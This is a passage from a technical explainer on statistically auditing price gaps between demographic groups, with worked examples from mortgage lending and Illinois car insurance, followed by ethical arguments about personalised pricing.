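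This is good evidence against different treatment by the same lender, but the gap in profit remains. Lenders earned about $130 more on the average loan to a Black borrower, because they made more from anyone who chose low upfront costs, and Black borrowers chose them more often. The running example also has equal prices for equal features and a higher margin from one group. Bhutta and Hizmo think differences in savings or preferences more likely explain these choices, though they cannot rule out that lenders steered the borrowers.

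Bhutta and Hizmo's adjustment for the lender also narrows the question by removing any gap that arises because minority borrowers more often use expensive lenders. That makes sense in an audit of one company, but not in a study of what minority borrowers pay across the market. Without this adjustment, they found a larger gap in lenders' revenue.

Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, show that adjusting for points can mislead. In the same set of loans, minority and white borrowers with the same rate may pay the same upfront costs, which suggests equal treatment, while minority borrowers may pay a higher rate than white borrowers with the same upfront costs, which suggests discrimination. This can happen because borrowers choose the rate and the points together, and different groups may choose differently.

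Zhang and Willen instead compare the menus of rates and points that lenders offer. They cannot see the menus, but they can see which loans borrowers got. A loan with a lower rate and fewer points is better than one with a higher rate and more points, whatever the borrower prefers. They calculate whether identical menus and different preferences could have produced the loans in the data. If not, they estimate the smallest average difference in menus that could have produced them.

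The method was applied to loans from 2018 and 2019. On loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, Black borrowers would on average have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher (about $50 a year on a $300,000 loan) in exchange for white borrowers' menus. For Hispanic borrowers, the figure was 1.5 basis points. The method detected no difference on FHA loans.

These results support Bhutta and Hizmo on FHA loans. On the other loans, they support Bartlett and colleagues' finding of a gap, but suggest a smaller one. Since 1.7 is a minimum, the true difference could be larger. The early draft's figure of 8 basis points is probably too high, because it includes any gap that borrowers' choices of points would explain.

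More recent figures do not settle the matter. National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* reports on research at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator. On conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 6 basis points more than white borrowers. They also paid more in points, which makes it unlikely that they were simply accepting higher rates in exchange for lower upfront costs. But they received more help with those costs too, and Zhang and Willen warn that comparing average rates and fees can give false results in either direction.

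Early repayment, like default, is a cost to investors that varies between borrowers. When interest rates fall, many people refinance and repay their old loans early, so investors lose the higher interest they had expected. Zhang and Willen cite evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers refinance less often, which makes their loans more valuable to investors than those of similar white borrowers. Adjusting for this difference would strengthen the case against the lenders.

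### Reporting three gaps together

No single adjustment suits every reader of an audit, so auditors should report the raw gap, the cost-adjusted gap and the fully adjusted gap side by side. The cost-adjusted gap is the difference in average markup. The fully adjusted gap compares customers who are alike on every recorded input to the price except the protected attribute.

| Version of the running example | Raw gap | Cost-adjusted gap | Fully adjusted gap |
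|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase history sets the price | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Customers with the history cost 30 to serve | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Retailer adds 3 for women | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Retailer adds 3 for browsing women's clothing | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Coupon available only in the app | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The difference between the raw and cost-adjusted gaps is the part that cost can justify. If the cost-adjusted gap is large but the fully adjusted gap is zero, the difference in markup comes through the system's inputs, so the auditor should examine each of them. An auditor who reported only the last column would miss both the disguised surcharge and the app-only coupon.

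A fully adjusted gap above zero suggests that the seller uses the protected attribute itself, but an input missing from the records could also cause such a gap. A paired test can distinguish between these two explanations.

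## Testing the gap and reaching a verdict

An auditor who samples a retailer's customers will rarely measure the true gap exactly, whether it is 8, as in the running example, or zero, as at a retailer that treats both groups alike. A verdict therefore depends on how far the measured gap could be from the true one, and on the tolerance, the largest gap that a regulator, firm or auditor has decided in advance to accept.

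### Choices to make before seeing the prices

In Huang and Hooker's protocol, the auditor fixes every choice before examining the data: the measure, the protected attribute and how to determine who has it, the legitimate factors, the tolerance, the accepted error rate, the formula for the standard error and the sample design. The auditor then collects all the prices within a short period, in case the seller updates its system, and records the time and the system's version with each price. Finally, the auditor estimates the gap, calculates a confidence interval around it and compares the interval with the tolerance.

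A firm that picks its tolerance after measuring the gap can pass with almost any result. The gap of 8 is 16% of the mean price of 50, so the retailer would fail with a tolerance of 5% and pass with one of 20%.

The 5% figure comes from the Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 draft rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The rule would require an insurer to look for the cause if a racial group's premium rates were at least 5% above the average. Colorado had not adopted such testing rules as of June 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The draft gives no reason for choosing 5%, and Huang and Hooker leave basing tolerances on consumer harm to future work. For the retailer, 5% of the mean price is 2.5, the tolerance used below.

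### Why statistical significance does not settle the question

A conventional significance test assumes that the true gap is zero. The measured gap counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large less than 5% of the time.

Suppose the auditor samples 10 women and 10 men and measures a gap of 8. Prices within each group have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 20² = 84. The standard error, which describes how much the measured gap typically varies between samples, is √(84/10 + 84/10), or about 4.1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from −0.03 to 16.03. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant. This result is not evidence that the prices are fair, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 16.

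Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 50.5% of women and 49.5% of men had the purchase history, the gap would be 0.2, or 0.4% of the mean price. With 100,000 customers in each group, the standard error would be 0.045 and the gap would be highly statistically significant, although hardly anyone would care about a gap that small.

Colorado's draft uses both kinds of test. An insurer first checks whether a difference is statistically significant and, if it is, whether it reaches 5%. This spares large insurers from explaining trivial gaps. But an insurer whose gap isn't significant doesn't have to test further, so one with few minority customers could avoid scrutiny because its sample is small. Under the same rule, the retailer with 10 women and 10 men in the sample could also stop testing.

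### Equivalence testing and its three verdicts

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and passes the seller only if the data rule this out. The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two products are equivalent, not just that a trial found no difference.

The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, abbreviated to TOST. With a tolerance of 2.5, one tests whether the gap is below 2.5 and the other whether it is above −2.5, each with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that it is. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2.5 and 2.5. The interval is

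measured gap ± 1.645 × standard error.

The interval is a 90% interval because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side. Huang and Hooker use it to reach one of three verdicts. A seller passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is insufficient information.

| Customers per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Verdict with a tolerance of 2.5 |
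|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 6.9 to 9.1 | Fail |
| 10 | 8 | 1.3 to 14.7 | Insufficient information |
| 400 | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Insufficient information |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Pass |

With only 10 customers per group, the formula makes the interval slightly too narrow. The third row shows that a measured gap within the tolerance is not enough for a pass, because the true gap could still be 3.

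If the information is insufficient, the auditor should collect more data or take some other step agreed in advance. An auditor who keeps adding customers and stops as soon as the interval clears the limit will be wrong more often than the stated 5% of the time, because each look at the data is another chance to be wrong. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses audits that test against a tolerance as the data arrive and allow only a limited number of queries.

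Equivalence testing places the burden of proof on the seller, which Huang and Hooker think is right because the seller controls the pricing system. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, place it on the auditor instead. They assume the gap is within the tolerance and certify a violation only on strong evidence, because a false accusation is harmful. In large samples, their test for a violation amounts to checking whether the lower end of the 90% interval exceeds the tolerance.

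The two approaches agree about the first row of the table. They differ over sellers with too little data, because equivalence testing does not clear these sellers, while Tang and colleagues' test does not find them in violation. The three-verdict system protects against both wrongly clearing and wrongly accusing a seller, provided that nobody treats insufficient information as a pass or a fail. Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. These would be better suited to a firm monitoring its own prices than to a regulator about to impose a fine.

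The tolerance for a price gap can depend on which group the gap favours. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends its test to unequal limits, which would let a regulator accept a larger gap in favour of a disadvantaged group than against it.

### How many customers to sample

The sample has to be large enough to make a clear verdict likely. Huang and Hooker give a formula that starts from a small pilot sample:

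n ≥ n₀s²(z₁ + z₂)² / (Δ − d)².

Here n₀ is the number of customers per group in the pilot, s is the standard error it produced, Δ is the gap the auditor expects and d is the tolerance. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of reaching the correct verdict. If the sample of 10 women and 10 men serves as the pilot, n₀ is 10 and s is 4.1, so the auditor needs about 35 customers per group to show that a gap of 8 exceeds a tolerance of 2.5.

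The number of customers the auditor needs rises steeply as the true gap approaches the tolerance. A retailer with a true gap of 2 should pass, but its gap is only 0.5 below the tolerance, so the auditor would need about 4,900 customers per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the tolerance.

For a retailer with no gap, the formula gives 198 per group. This is too few, because the formula allows for error in only one direction, and an error in either direction could make this retailer fail. With 198 per group, it would pass only about 60% of the time, and it would need about 274 for an 80% chance. With fewer than 87, it could not pass even if the measured gap were exactly zero, because the interval would be wider than the tolerance band.

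These figures assume groups of equal size. If women made up only 10% of the retailer's customers, a random sample of 800 would include about 80 of them, and the interval would extend 1.8 either side of the measured gap, compared with 1.1 for a sample of 400 women and 400 men. An auditor who studies a small minority should therefore make its members a larger share of the sample than they are of the customers.

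### Standard errors when the same profile always gets the same price

Most statistical software calculates a regression's standard errors by assuming that prices vary randomly around the regression line, by similar amounts for every kind of customer. Huang and Hooker object that a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price each time it receives the same profile. The unexplained variation in prices then reflects the part of the pricing rule that the auditor's equation does not capture. The uncertainty comes from which customers happened to be in the sample.

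The ordinary formula can greatly understate the standard error. Suppose a sample contains 900 men, all offered 50, and 100 women, half offered 30 and half offered 70. The measured gap is zero. Men's prices don't vary, so all the uncertainty comes from the 100 women, and the correct standard error is √(400/100) = 2. The ordinary formula gives 0.67 because it averages the variation over all 1,000 people.

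| Whose prices vary | Ordinary standard error | Correct standard error | Ordinary verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 women's | 0.67 | 2 | Pass | Insufficient information |
| The 900 men's | 2 | 0.67 | Insufficient information | Pass |

The ordinary formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, and an auditor can't fix it by adding a safety margin.

Huang and Hooker recommend a robust estimator called HC3, which most statistical packages include:

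(X′X)⁻¹ [Σ xᵢxᵢ′ rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)²] (X′X)⁻¹.

X is the table of the sampled customers' groups and legitimate factors, xᵢ is customer i's row in it, and rᵢ is that customer's residual, the part of their price that the regression does not explain. hᵢ is larger for customers with unusual characteristics, and dividing by (1 − hᵢ)² corrects for the regression's tendency to fit them too closely. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the entry for the protected attribute. Because the formula uses each customer's own residual, a group with widely varying prices adds more uncertainty than one with uniform prices.

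Fixed prices alone do not make the ordinary formula wrong. It remains correct when the size of the unexplained differences is unrelated to the variables in the regression, as in the running example, where women's and men's prices have the same variance and both methods give the same answer. Huang and Hooker call the formula "structurally invalid" for algorithms, but their own mathematics supports only the milder conclusion. An auditor still has little reason not to use HC3, since it takes almost no extra computation.

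### Random prices, language models and complete records

If a seller randomises prices, the robust formula still works as long as each sampled customer gets a separate random draw, because the extra variation enlarges the residuals and so widens the interval. If the seller instead draws one price for a whole store, a hundred of its customers provide little more evidence than one, so the auditor has to use a version of the formula that treats the store as the unit.

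A language model that quotes prices may give a different price each time it receives the same request. Suppose such a model sets the prices in the running example, and its quotes for any one profile have a standard deviation of 5. An auditor collects 100 quotes for each of 10 female and 10 male profiles. Treating these as 2,000 separate customers gives an interval of 7.2 to 8.8 for the gap. This is too narrow, because repeating requests reduces only the noise in the model's answers and there are still just 20 profiles. Averaging the quotes for each profile first gives a correct interval of about 1.2 to 14.8.

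When an auditor has the price offered to every customer, the gap those customers faced has no sampling error. If the complete log shows a gap of 8 and the tolerance is 2.5, the auditor can conclude that the retailer exceeds the tolerance without calculating an interval. An interval is useful for questions about future customers, or about whether a randomised system favours one group, since even a system that favours neither group will produce some gap in any one month.

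A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If analysts infer gender from first names and mislabel some customers, for example, a larger sample narrows the interval around the measured gap of 6.4, not the true gap of 8.

### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried their procedure on data that ProPublica and the consumer group Consumer Reports gathered for a 2017 investigation. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how the journalists bought quotes by ZIP code and obtained claims figures from state regulators. Their main analysis used a single driver profile, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year.

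The journalists fitted one curve relating premiums to average claims costs in mostly minority ZIP codes and another for the remaining ZIP codes, then compared the two in riskier areas. In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10% more in minority areas than in other areas of similar risk. The journalists did not set a tolerance or calculate uncertainty intervals for these ratios, so they found disparities but did not reach a pass or fail verdict.

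The re-analysis covers the same 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes, of which 104 have a non-white majority. Huang and Hooker ran this regression for each insurer:

log(premium) = μ + β(minority area) + γ log(claims cost) + ψ(Chicago) + r.

Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the adjusted ratio of premiums in minority areas to premiums in other areas. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, has a β of 0.087 and a ratio of 1.09. A 9% increase on the mean premium of $370 is $34 a year. Metropolitan Property and Casualty has the largest gap, $158, with a ratio of 1.43.

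An insurer had to meet two limits to pass. Its gap had to be within 5% of the mean premium, or $18.51, and its ratio had to be between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 failed. But the table of results contains a different story for each limit:

| Limit applied alone | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of $18.51 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Ratio of 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

An insurer can be within the ratio limit and still exceed the dollar limit, because a ratio of 1.25 allows a gap of 25%, which is about $93 at the mean premium and five times the dollar limit. The running example also passes the ratio test, with women's average price 1.17 times men's, but its gap of 8 is more than three times the tolerance.

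The choice of limit therefore decides the outcome for half of the insurers. Huang and Hooker write that no interval comes near the ratio limit, but their table contradicts this. They also attribute the ratio limit to Colorado's draft, which does not contain one. The figure matches a benchmark from US employment discrimination law, and they do not explain why it would suit insurance premiums.

Switching to robust standard errors changed none of the verdicts, because the gaps were so large. The robust errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. For 14 insurers the two differed by more than 15%, which could change the verdict when a gap is close to the tolerance.

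Several features of the data weaken the finding that every insurer failed. The 34 companies belong to 15 groups, and some sister companies have identical results, so these are not 34 independent findings. The intervals are also hard to interpret. The dataset has a quote from every insurer in every ZIP code it covers, so this driver's gap across those ZIP codes has no sampling error. If the ZIP codes are meant to represent a wider set, the intervals are probably too narrow, because neighbouring ZIP codes often share an insurer's pricing territory.

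Chicago further complicates matters because a 1972 Illinois law requires each insurer to charge the same price throughout the city for cover against injuries to other people, though prices for property damage can vary. When ProPublica analysed Chicago separately, only eight of the 34 insurers charged over 10% more in its risky minority areas. Country Mutual showed no difference there, so its adjusted gap of $110 in the re-analysis probably arises outside the city. Huang and Hooker recommend repeating a failed test within separate areas, which would show where the gap comes from, but they did not do so for Illinois.

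They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a definitive audit of any insurer. The quotes are for one driver and are not premiums that anyone paid. The regression adjusts for only two factors, though regulators may accept others, and compares neighbourhoods instead of individual customers.

### The insurers' objection

James Lynch, chief actuary at the industry-funded Insurance Information Institute, made a more basic criticism in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He objected that the original investigation compared one driver's premium with the average claims of everyone in the area, and this objection applies equally to the re-analysis.

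Suppose that people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost an insurer $200 each in claims, and people who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives 5,000. The insurer would charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in either area, which is what that driver costs. That premium equals average claims in the first area but is double the average in the minority area, so comparing premiums with average claims wrongly suggests that the insurer overcharges in the minority area.

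ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles with consistent results (*ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, Insurance Journal, 2017). This does not meet the objection, because in Lynch's example the ratio of price to average claims is twice as high in the minority area for any profile. A 5,000-mile driver, for instance, pays $100 in both areas, which is half the average claims in the first area and equal to them in the minority area.

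The journalists have better evidence on a separate complaint, that statewide averages may not match an individual insurer's claims. One company, Nationwide, had disclosed its own losses in California, and using them instead of the state's figures raised the measured disparity at its subsidiary from 14% to 21%. The journalists also pointed out that insurers who object to the use of averages don't publish their own losses by ZIP code.

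The industry prefers to compare loss ratios, which are total claims divided by total premiums. If insurers overcharge an area relative to its risk, its loss ratio should be low. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) gives trade-association figures for Illinois. The ratio in Chicago was 55.0% in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% in other neighbourhoods. In the rest of the state, the ratios were 57.2% and 58.5% respectively. In Chicago, minority neighbourhoods therefore paid about 2% less per dollar of claims than other neighbourhoods, while in the rest of the state they paid about 2% more. Both differences are much smaller than the 9% to 43% in the re-analysis.

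The Missouri Department of Insurance reached a similar conclusion in *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018). ProPublica had found disparities not justified by risk at 21 of 25 insurers in the state. But the department found a loss ratio of 70.1% in ZIP codes where minorities made up over 80% of residents, compared with 62.5% where they made up less than 20%. On that measure, drivers in minority areas paid less relative to their claims.

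Loss ratios account for the mix of drivers in each area, so they seriously challenge the claim that minority neighbourhoods as a whole pay too much for their risk. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular driver is overcharged. Insurers could overcharge careful drivers in minority areas and undercharge others there, and the area's average loss ratio would still look normal. The ratios also combine many insurers and cover only people who bought a policy, so they could miss a company whose high quotes sent minority customers to a competitor. Lynch's Illinois figures come from presentation slides that do not describe the method.

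The quotes show that this teacher would pay more in minority areas than the difference in average claims can explain, but not that she would pay more than her own risk justifies. To settle that, an auditor would need each insurer's claims by area for drivers like her.

### Testing whether a variable acts as a proxy

When a seller fails the test, the next step is to find out which of its inputs produce the gap. Huang and Hooker test for proxies by regressing price on a suspected proxy and the legitimate factors, first without the protected attribute and then with it. If the proxy's coefficient changes when the attribute is added, the proxy was picking up part of the attribute's effect in the first regression.

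In the version of the running example where the retailer adds 3 to the price for every woman, a regression of price on purchase history alone gives a coefficient of 21.2. The real effect of purchase history is 20, and the other 1.2 arises because women, who pay the surcharge, are more likely to have the history. Adding gender to the regression lowers the coefficient to 20, a fall of about 6%.

To judge whether a shift could be due to chance, the auditor needs its standard error. The variance of the difference between two estimates a and b is

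Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

Huang and Hooker report that standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and drops the last term. But both regressions use the same prices for the same customers, so their estimates rise and fall together, and the shift is much more precise than either estimate. Including the term reduced the standard error by 92% on average in the Illinois data, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the two estimates. The correction is needed whether or not the prices are random.

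They applied the test to the coefficient on an area's claims costs. For Farmers Automobile, it shifted by 22%. This was 1.07 standard errors under the uncorrected formula and 12.6 under the corrected one, where 1.645 counts as significant. None of the 34 insurers had a significant shift before the correction, and all of them did afterwards. A variable also had to shift by more than 10% to count as a proxy, which left 16 insurers. (The text says 17 in places, but the tables list 16.)

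The 10% threshold is Huang and Hooker's own judgement, and raising it to 11% would reduce the count from 16 to 11. Some threshold is still necessary, because coefficients almost always change a little when an auditor adds a variable. Under Colorado's draft, any such change would count as proof that a variable is unfairly discriminatory.

The test has a larger weakness, which better standard errors cannot fix. It can detect less when an auditor records the inputs to a pricing formula more completely. In the original running example, purchase history causes the whole gap of 8, but its coefficient is 20 with or without gender in the regression, so the test finds no proxy. The test also misses the disguised surcharge for browsing women's clothing if the regression includes both inputs, because adding gender then changes nothing.

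The coefficients in the Illinois regression moved because it lacked most of the insurers' inputs. The only variable available to test was the claims cost, which the main audit accepts as a legitimate factor. The 16 results therefore do not show which inputs those insurers use as proxies for race.

The comparison is more informative when the outcome is what the seller is trying to predict, rather than the price. Huang and Hooker mention that the FTC used it this way in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race in predicting the cost of claims. If a score predicts claims less strongly once race is in the model, some of its apparent predictive power came from its correlation with race, even if the insurer's price formula never used race.

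## Why a gap can be unfair when each price has a reason

An audit can show that women face higher prices than men on average, and by how much, but it can't show that this is wrong. The retailer in the running example could accept every figure and still defend its prices.

### The retailer's defence

The retailer bases its prices on a forecast of demand, treats women and men with the same purchase history alike and holds no data on gender, so the gap is not a sign of ill will towards women. Anyone who thinks 60 is too much can also decline to buy the product.

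Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, sets out this defence at length before arguing against it. Suppose Bill pays $20 for a gallon of milk that Alex gets for $4. Bill agreed to the price, which suggests the milk was worth at least that much to him. If Alex had bought it in a sale that Bill just missed, most people would say Bill was unlucky rather than wronged. According to the defence, the same two prices should not become unfair just because a computer sets them.

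A single price also benefits customers unequally. If milk costs everyone $5, a customer who would have paid up to $20 gains $15, while a customer who would have paid at most $5 gains nothing. This gain, called consumer surplus, is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price. Someone who wants customers to benefit equally from a product therefore has a reason to charge them different prices.

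Some products would not be made if every customer had to be charged the same price. *Progressive Pricing* (Coker and Izaret, 2020) gives the example of a program that costs $100,000 to develop and $1 per copy. 2,500 potential customers would pay $30, another 2,500 would pay $10 and a further 5,000 would pay $5. The best single price is $30, which brings in $72,500 after the cost of the copies, so the company can't recover its investment. Charging each group what it would pay brings in $115,000 after the cost of the copies. The customers who pay $30 have little to complain about, because the program would not be made at a single price.

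The retailer in the running example can't use that last argument, because it would make a profit at a single price. The other arguments apply to it, and they are easier to judge with numbers.

### Surplus and access in the running example

The natural benchmark is the retailer's most profitable uniform price, meaning one price for all customers. At any price p up to 60, a share 1 − p/75 of all customers would buy, so the most profitable uniform price is (75 + 20)/2 = 47.5.

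Among customers with the same upper limit g, those who buy at price p gain (g − p)/2 on average, and a share (g − p)/g of them buy. Counting people who don't buy as gaining nothing, the average surplus is

(g − p)²/(2g).

For customers with the purchase history, average surplus falls from 13.78 at the uniform price to 8 at their personalised price of 60. For the others, it rises from 1.30 at the uniform price to 3.33 at their personalised price of 40.

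| | Uniform price of 47.5 | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average offered price: women | 47.5 | 54 |
| Average offered price: men | 47.5 | 46 |
| Share who buy: women | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Share who buy: men | 30.3% | 35.3% |
| Average consumer surplus: women | 10.04 | 6.60 |
| Average consumer surplus: men | 5.05 | 4.73 |
| Retailer's profit per customer | 10.08 | 11.33 |

Women lose about a third of their surplus under personalised pricing. Men lose 6% of theirs, even though their average price falls and 70% of them are offered a lower price than before. The 30% of men with the purchase history lose 5.78 each, and the other men gain 2.03 each, so men's total losses exceed their total gains.

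Equal prices and equal access conflict here. Personalised prices leave the number of units sold unchanged, but five fewer women in every hundred buy and five more men do, which narrows the difference between their purchase rates from 12.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Because the women are willing to pay more on average, they buy more often than men at any single price that both types of customer might pay. To equalise purchase rates, the retailer would have to charge women more. For this reason, Kallus and Zhou treat equal prices and equal access as separate aims.

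The gap of 8 also doesn't show who is worse off. Women face the higher prices, but their average surplus is larger than men's, at 6.60 compared with 4.73. The comparison with the uniform price shows that women bear most of the loss.

Personalisation does make customers more equal, but the difference in surplus between women and men shrinks from 5.0 to 1.9 because women lose more than men do. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few of them count it as an improvement. In Steinberg's milk example, the seller captures all the surplus. The price goes from $5 for everyone to $20 for Bill and $4 for Alex, who would pay no more than $4. Bill loses $15, and Alex gains a gallon of milk worth exactly what it cost.

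### Do poorer customers benefit?

The most popular argument for personalised pricing is that it helps people with less money. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that in practice it mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. CCIA's members have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for some markets.

To see when it works, suppose that customers without the purchase history have an upper limit of 40 instead of 60. The best uniform price is now 60, because the retailer earns more by selling only to customers with the history than by cutting the price for everyone. With personalised prices, it still charges those customers 60 but offers the others 30, and a quarter of the others buy. Nobody is worse off than under the uniform price, even though the average price gap is 12, compared with 8 in the original example.

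There is less evidence from real markets. Kallus and Zhou used a Swedish survey in which researchers asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. In Kallus and Zhou's model, 24.2% of people on low incomes would buy at the best uniform price and 27.5% with personalised prices, and revenue would rise by 1.7%. A separate price for each income group would achieve most of this increase in buyers, with 26.7% buying. They report that this option would earn less than a uniform price, which is odd because a seller free to set two prices could always make them equal. These estimates are based on what people said they would do, not on purchases.

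Their other case uses data from a lender that offered small loans at randomised interest rates. They estimate that personalised rates would let more women and more people on low incomes borrow than the best single rate would. Fewer better-off customers would borrow, because their rates would rise.

Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) provides the best field evidence. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a US recruitment site that charges employers to advertise jobs. In the first of two experiments, described in the 2021 working paper, they randomised the prices customers saw and used the responses to train a model of demand. The second tested the model's predictions on the site.

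The company had been charging less than the most profitable uniform price. Moving to that price would raise profit by 55%, and personalised prices would add another 19%, for a total increase of 86% over profit at the original price. Personalisation reduced total consumer surplus, but more than 60% of customers benefited. As with the men in the running example, a majority gained a little and a minority lost more. Dubé and Misra add that consumer welfare may rise on measures that give extra weight to worse-off customers.

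The majority's gain is measured against the most profitable uniform price, which was higher than ZipRecruiter's original price. A customer counted as gaining could therefore still pay more than before the research began. The customers were employers, so the experiment can't show whether poorer households gain.

A model of a ride-hailing platform gives a similar result. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, personalised fares would leave 62.5% of riders better off but reduce total consumer surplus by 2–3%. The riders who lose out would be those willing to pay more to avoid a wait. Some of them are presumably rich, but others may pay more because they are late for a shift.

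The claim that personalised pricing helps poorer customers fails when the seller's data reflect something other than how much money customers have. Staples and The Princeton Review, for example, varied prices by postcode, and their prices were high in some poorer areas. Whether personalisation helps poorer customers therefore depends on who would not buy at a uniform price and on what makes the seller's predictions differ between customers. A retailer that makes the claim could support it by publishing average prices and purchase rates by income.

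### Charging richer customers more on purpose

Coker and Izaret, who work at the Boston Consulting Group, argue that personalised pricing is ethically better than a uniform price, provided the seller charges each customer only part of what they would be willing to pay, for example half.

Their example is a magazine subscription. Alice earns $25,000 a month and needs the magazine for work. Bob, a student with $2,500 a month, reads it for interest and gets half as much out of it. If the price changes from $20 each to $35 for Alice and $5 for Bob, the publisher's revenue stays the same. Alice hardly notices the extra $15, but the saving matters to Bob, so their combined benefit rises by about 4%. The new prices are also better if the goal is equality, or improving the position of whoever is worst off.

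*Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues, 2024) found that this depends heavily on the numbers. If Alice and Bob have the same income, or if Bob is the rich one, charging Alice more reduces their combined benefit. Small psychological harms can also reverse the result. Suppose that both dislike the publisher's use of their data and that Alice resents paying more than Bob. If each of these feelings reduces a reader's benefit by just 2.2% of what the subscription is worth to them, the combined benefit is no higher than with equal prices. On the two measures that favour equality, personalised prices still do better when each reduction is 5%.

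Coker and Izaret's argument has a more basic problem as a defence of an ordinary retailer. It supports redistribution between customers, because it holds the seller's revenue constant and Alice's extra payment goes entirely to Bob. In the running example, average consumer surplus falls by 1.88 per customer and the retailer's profit rises by 1.25, so the retailer is mostly redistributing from customers to itself.

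### When willingness to pay reflects need

Coker and Izaret concede that the reason for a high willingness to pay matters. They see nothing suspect in charging a customer more because of a higher income, but they rule out prices that exploit an emergency that makes a customer willing to pay more. They quote the philosopher John Locke's example of a ship that has lost its anchors and meets another with one to spare. Locke thought the captain with the spare anchor should charge the normal price, however much the other would pay.

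Mistakes can also raise willingness to pay. Mazrekaj and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how often they will use a gym. A seller who detects this optimism can charge them for visits they will never make.

Coker and Izaret treat these cases as exceptions that leave their main argument intact. That is reasonable only if sellers can recognise the exceptions, and a demand model may not distinguish a rich customer from a desperate one. An auditor can check whether prices rise where customers have fewer competing sellers or an urgent need, and whether one group is in that position more often.

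### Unchosen traits and past injustice

When customers discovered in 2000 that Amazon was selling the same DVDs at different prices, the economist Paul Krugman objected that "some people pay more just because of who they are". Nobody chooses their gender or ethnicity, so it seems unfair for either to predict what a person pays.

The retailer can reply that it charges for purchase history, which people do choose. Some prices that depend on unchosen traits are also popular, such as pensioners' discounts. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that justice concerns individuals, and that a group average ignores how benefits and burdens are spread within the group. A disadvantage in one good also need not be unjust if the overall distribution is just. In the running example, 30% of the women get the lower price, and anyone who complains on behalf of women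 as a group has to explain what complaint these women have.

One answer is that a price can make the effects of an earlier wrong worse. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a reason to avoid doing this, even if they had no part in the wrong. Her main example is a life insurer that charges more to a woman whose partner has abused her, because she is more likely to die. The price accurately reflects her risk, but the insurer bases it on the abuse, so it adds to the harm the abuse has already done her. Hellman thinks the same reasoning covers decisions based on the direct effects of an injustice, such as a lender's use of income when discrimination has lowered an applicant's pay.

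Hellman accepts that other reasons will often outweigh this one. She adds that an insurer that acts on it when its competitors don't may lose business to them, which is an argument for a law that binds all insurers. She answers the objection that sellers can't know why a correlation exists by saying that they should act on the best evidence they have.

Willingness to pay complicates the argument because past injustice can raise or lower it. If discrimination left a neighbourhood with few shops, a retailer that charges residents more because they have nowhere else to go adds to the harm. But if discrimination lowered people's wages, they will usually be willing to pay less, and a personalised price may be lower for them. Under Hellman's principle, some gaps are therefore unfair and others are not, and applying it requires an explanation of why one group is willing to pay more.

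Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality does special damage when it follows visible lines such as race or gender, even if it arose innocently. It feeds stereotypes, which lead people to expect less of the group and its members to expect less for themselves. Where social networks are also divided by race, one person's losses spread to others in the same group. Accurate predictions make these harms worse by reproducing the pattern. Eidelson thinks there is a strong reason to change the pattern even if no individual has been wronged.

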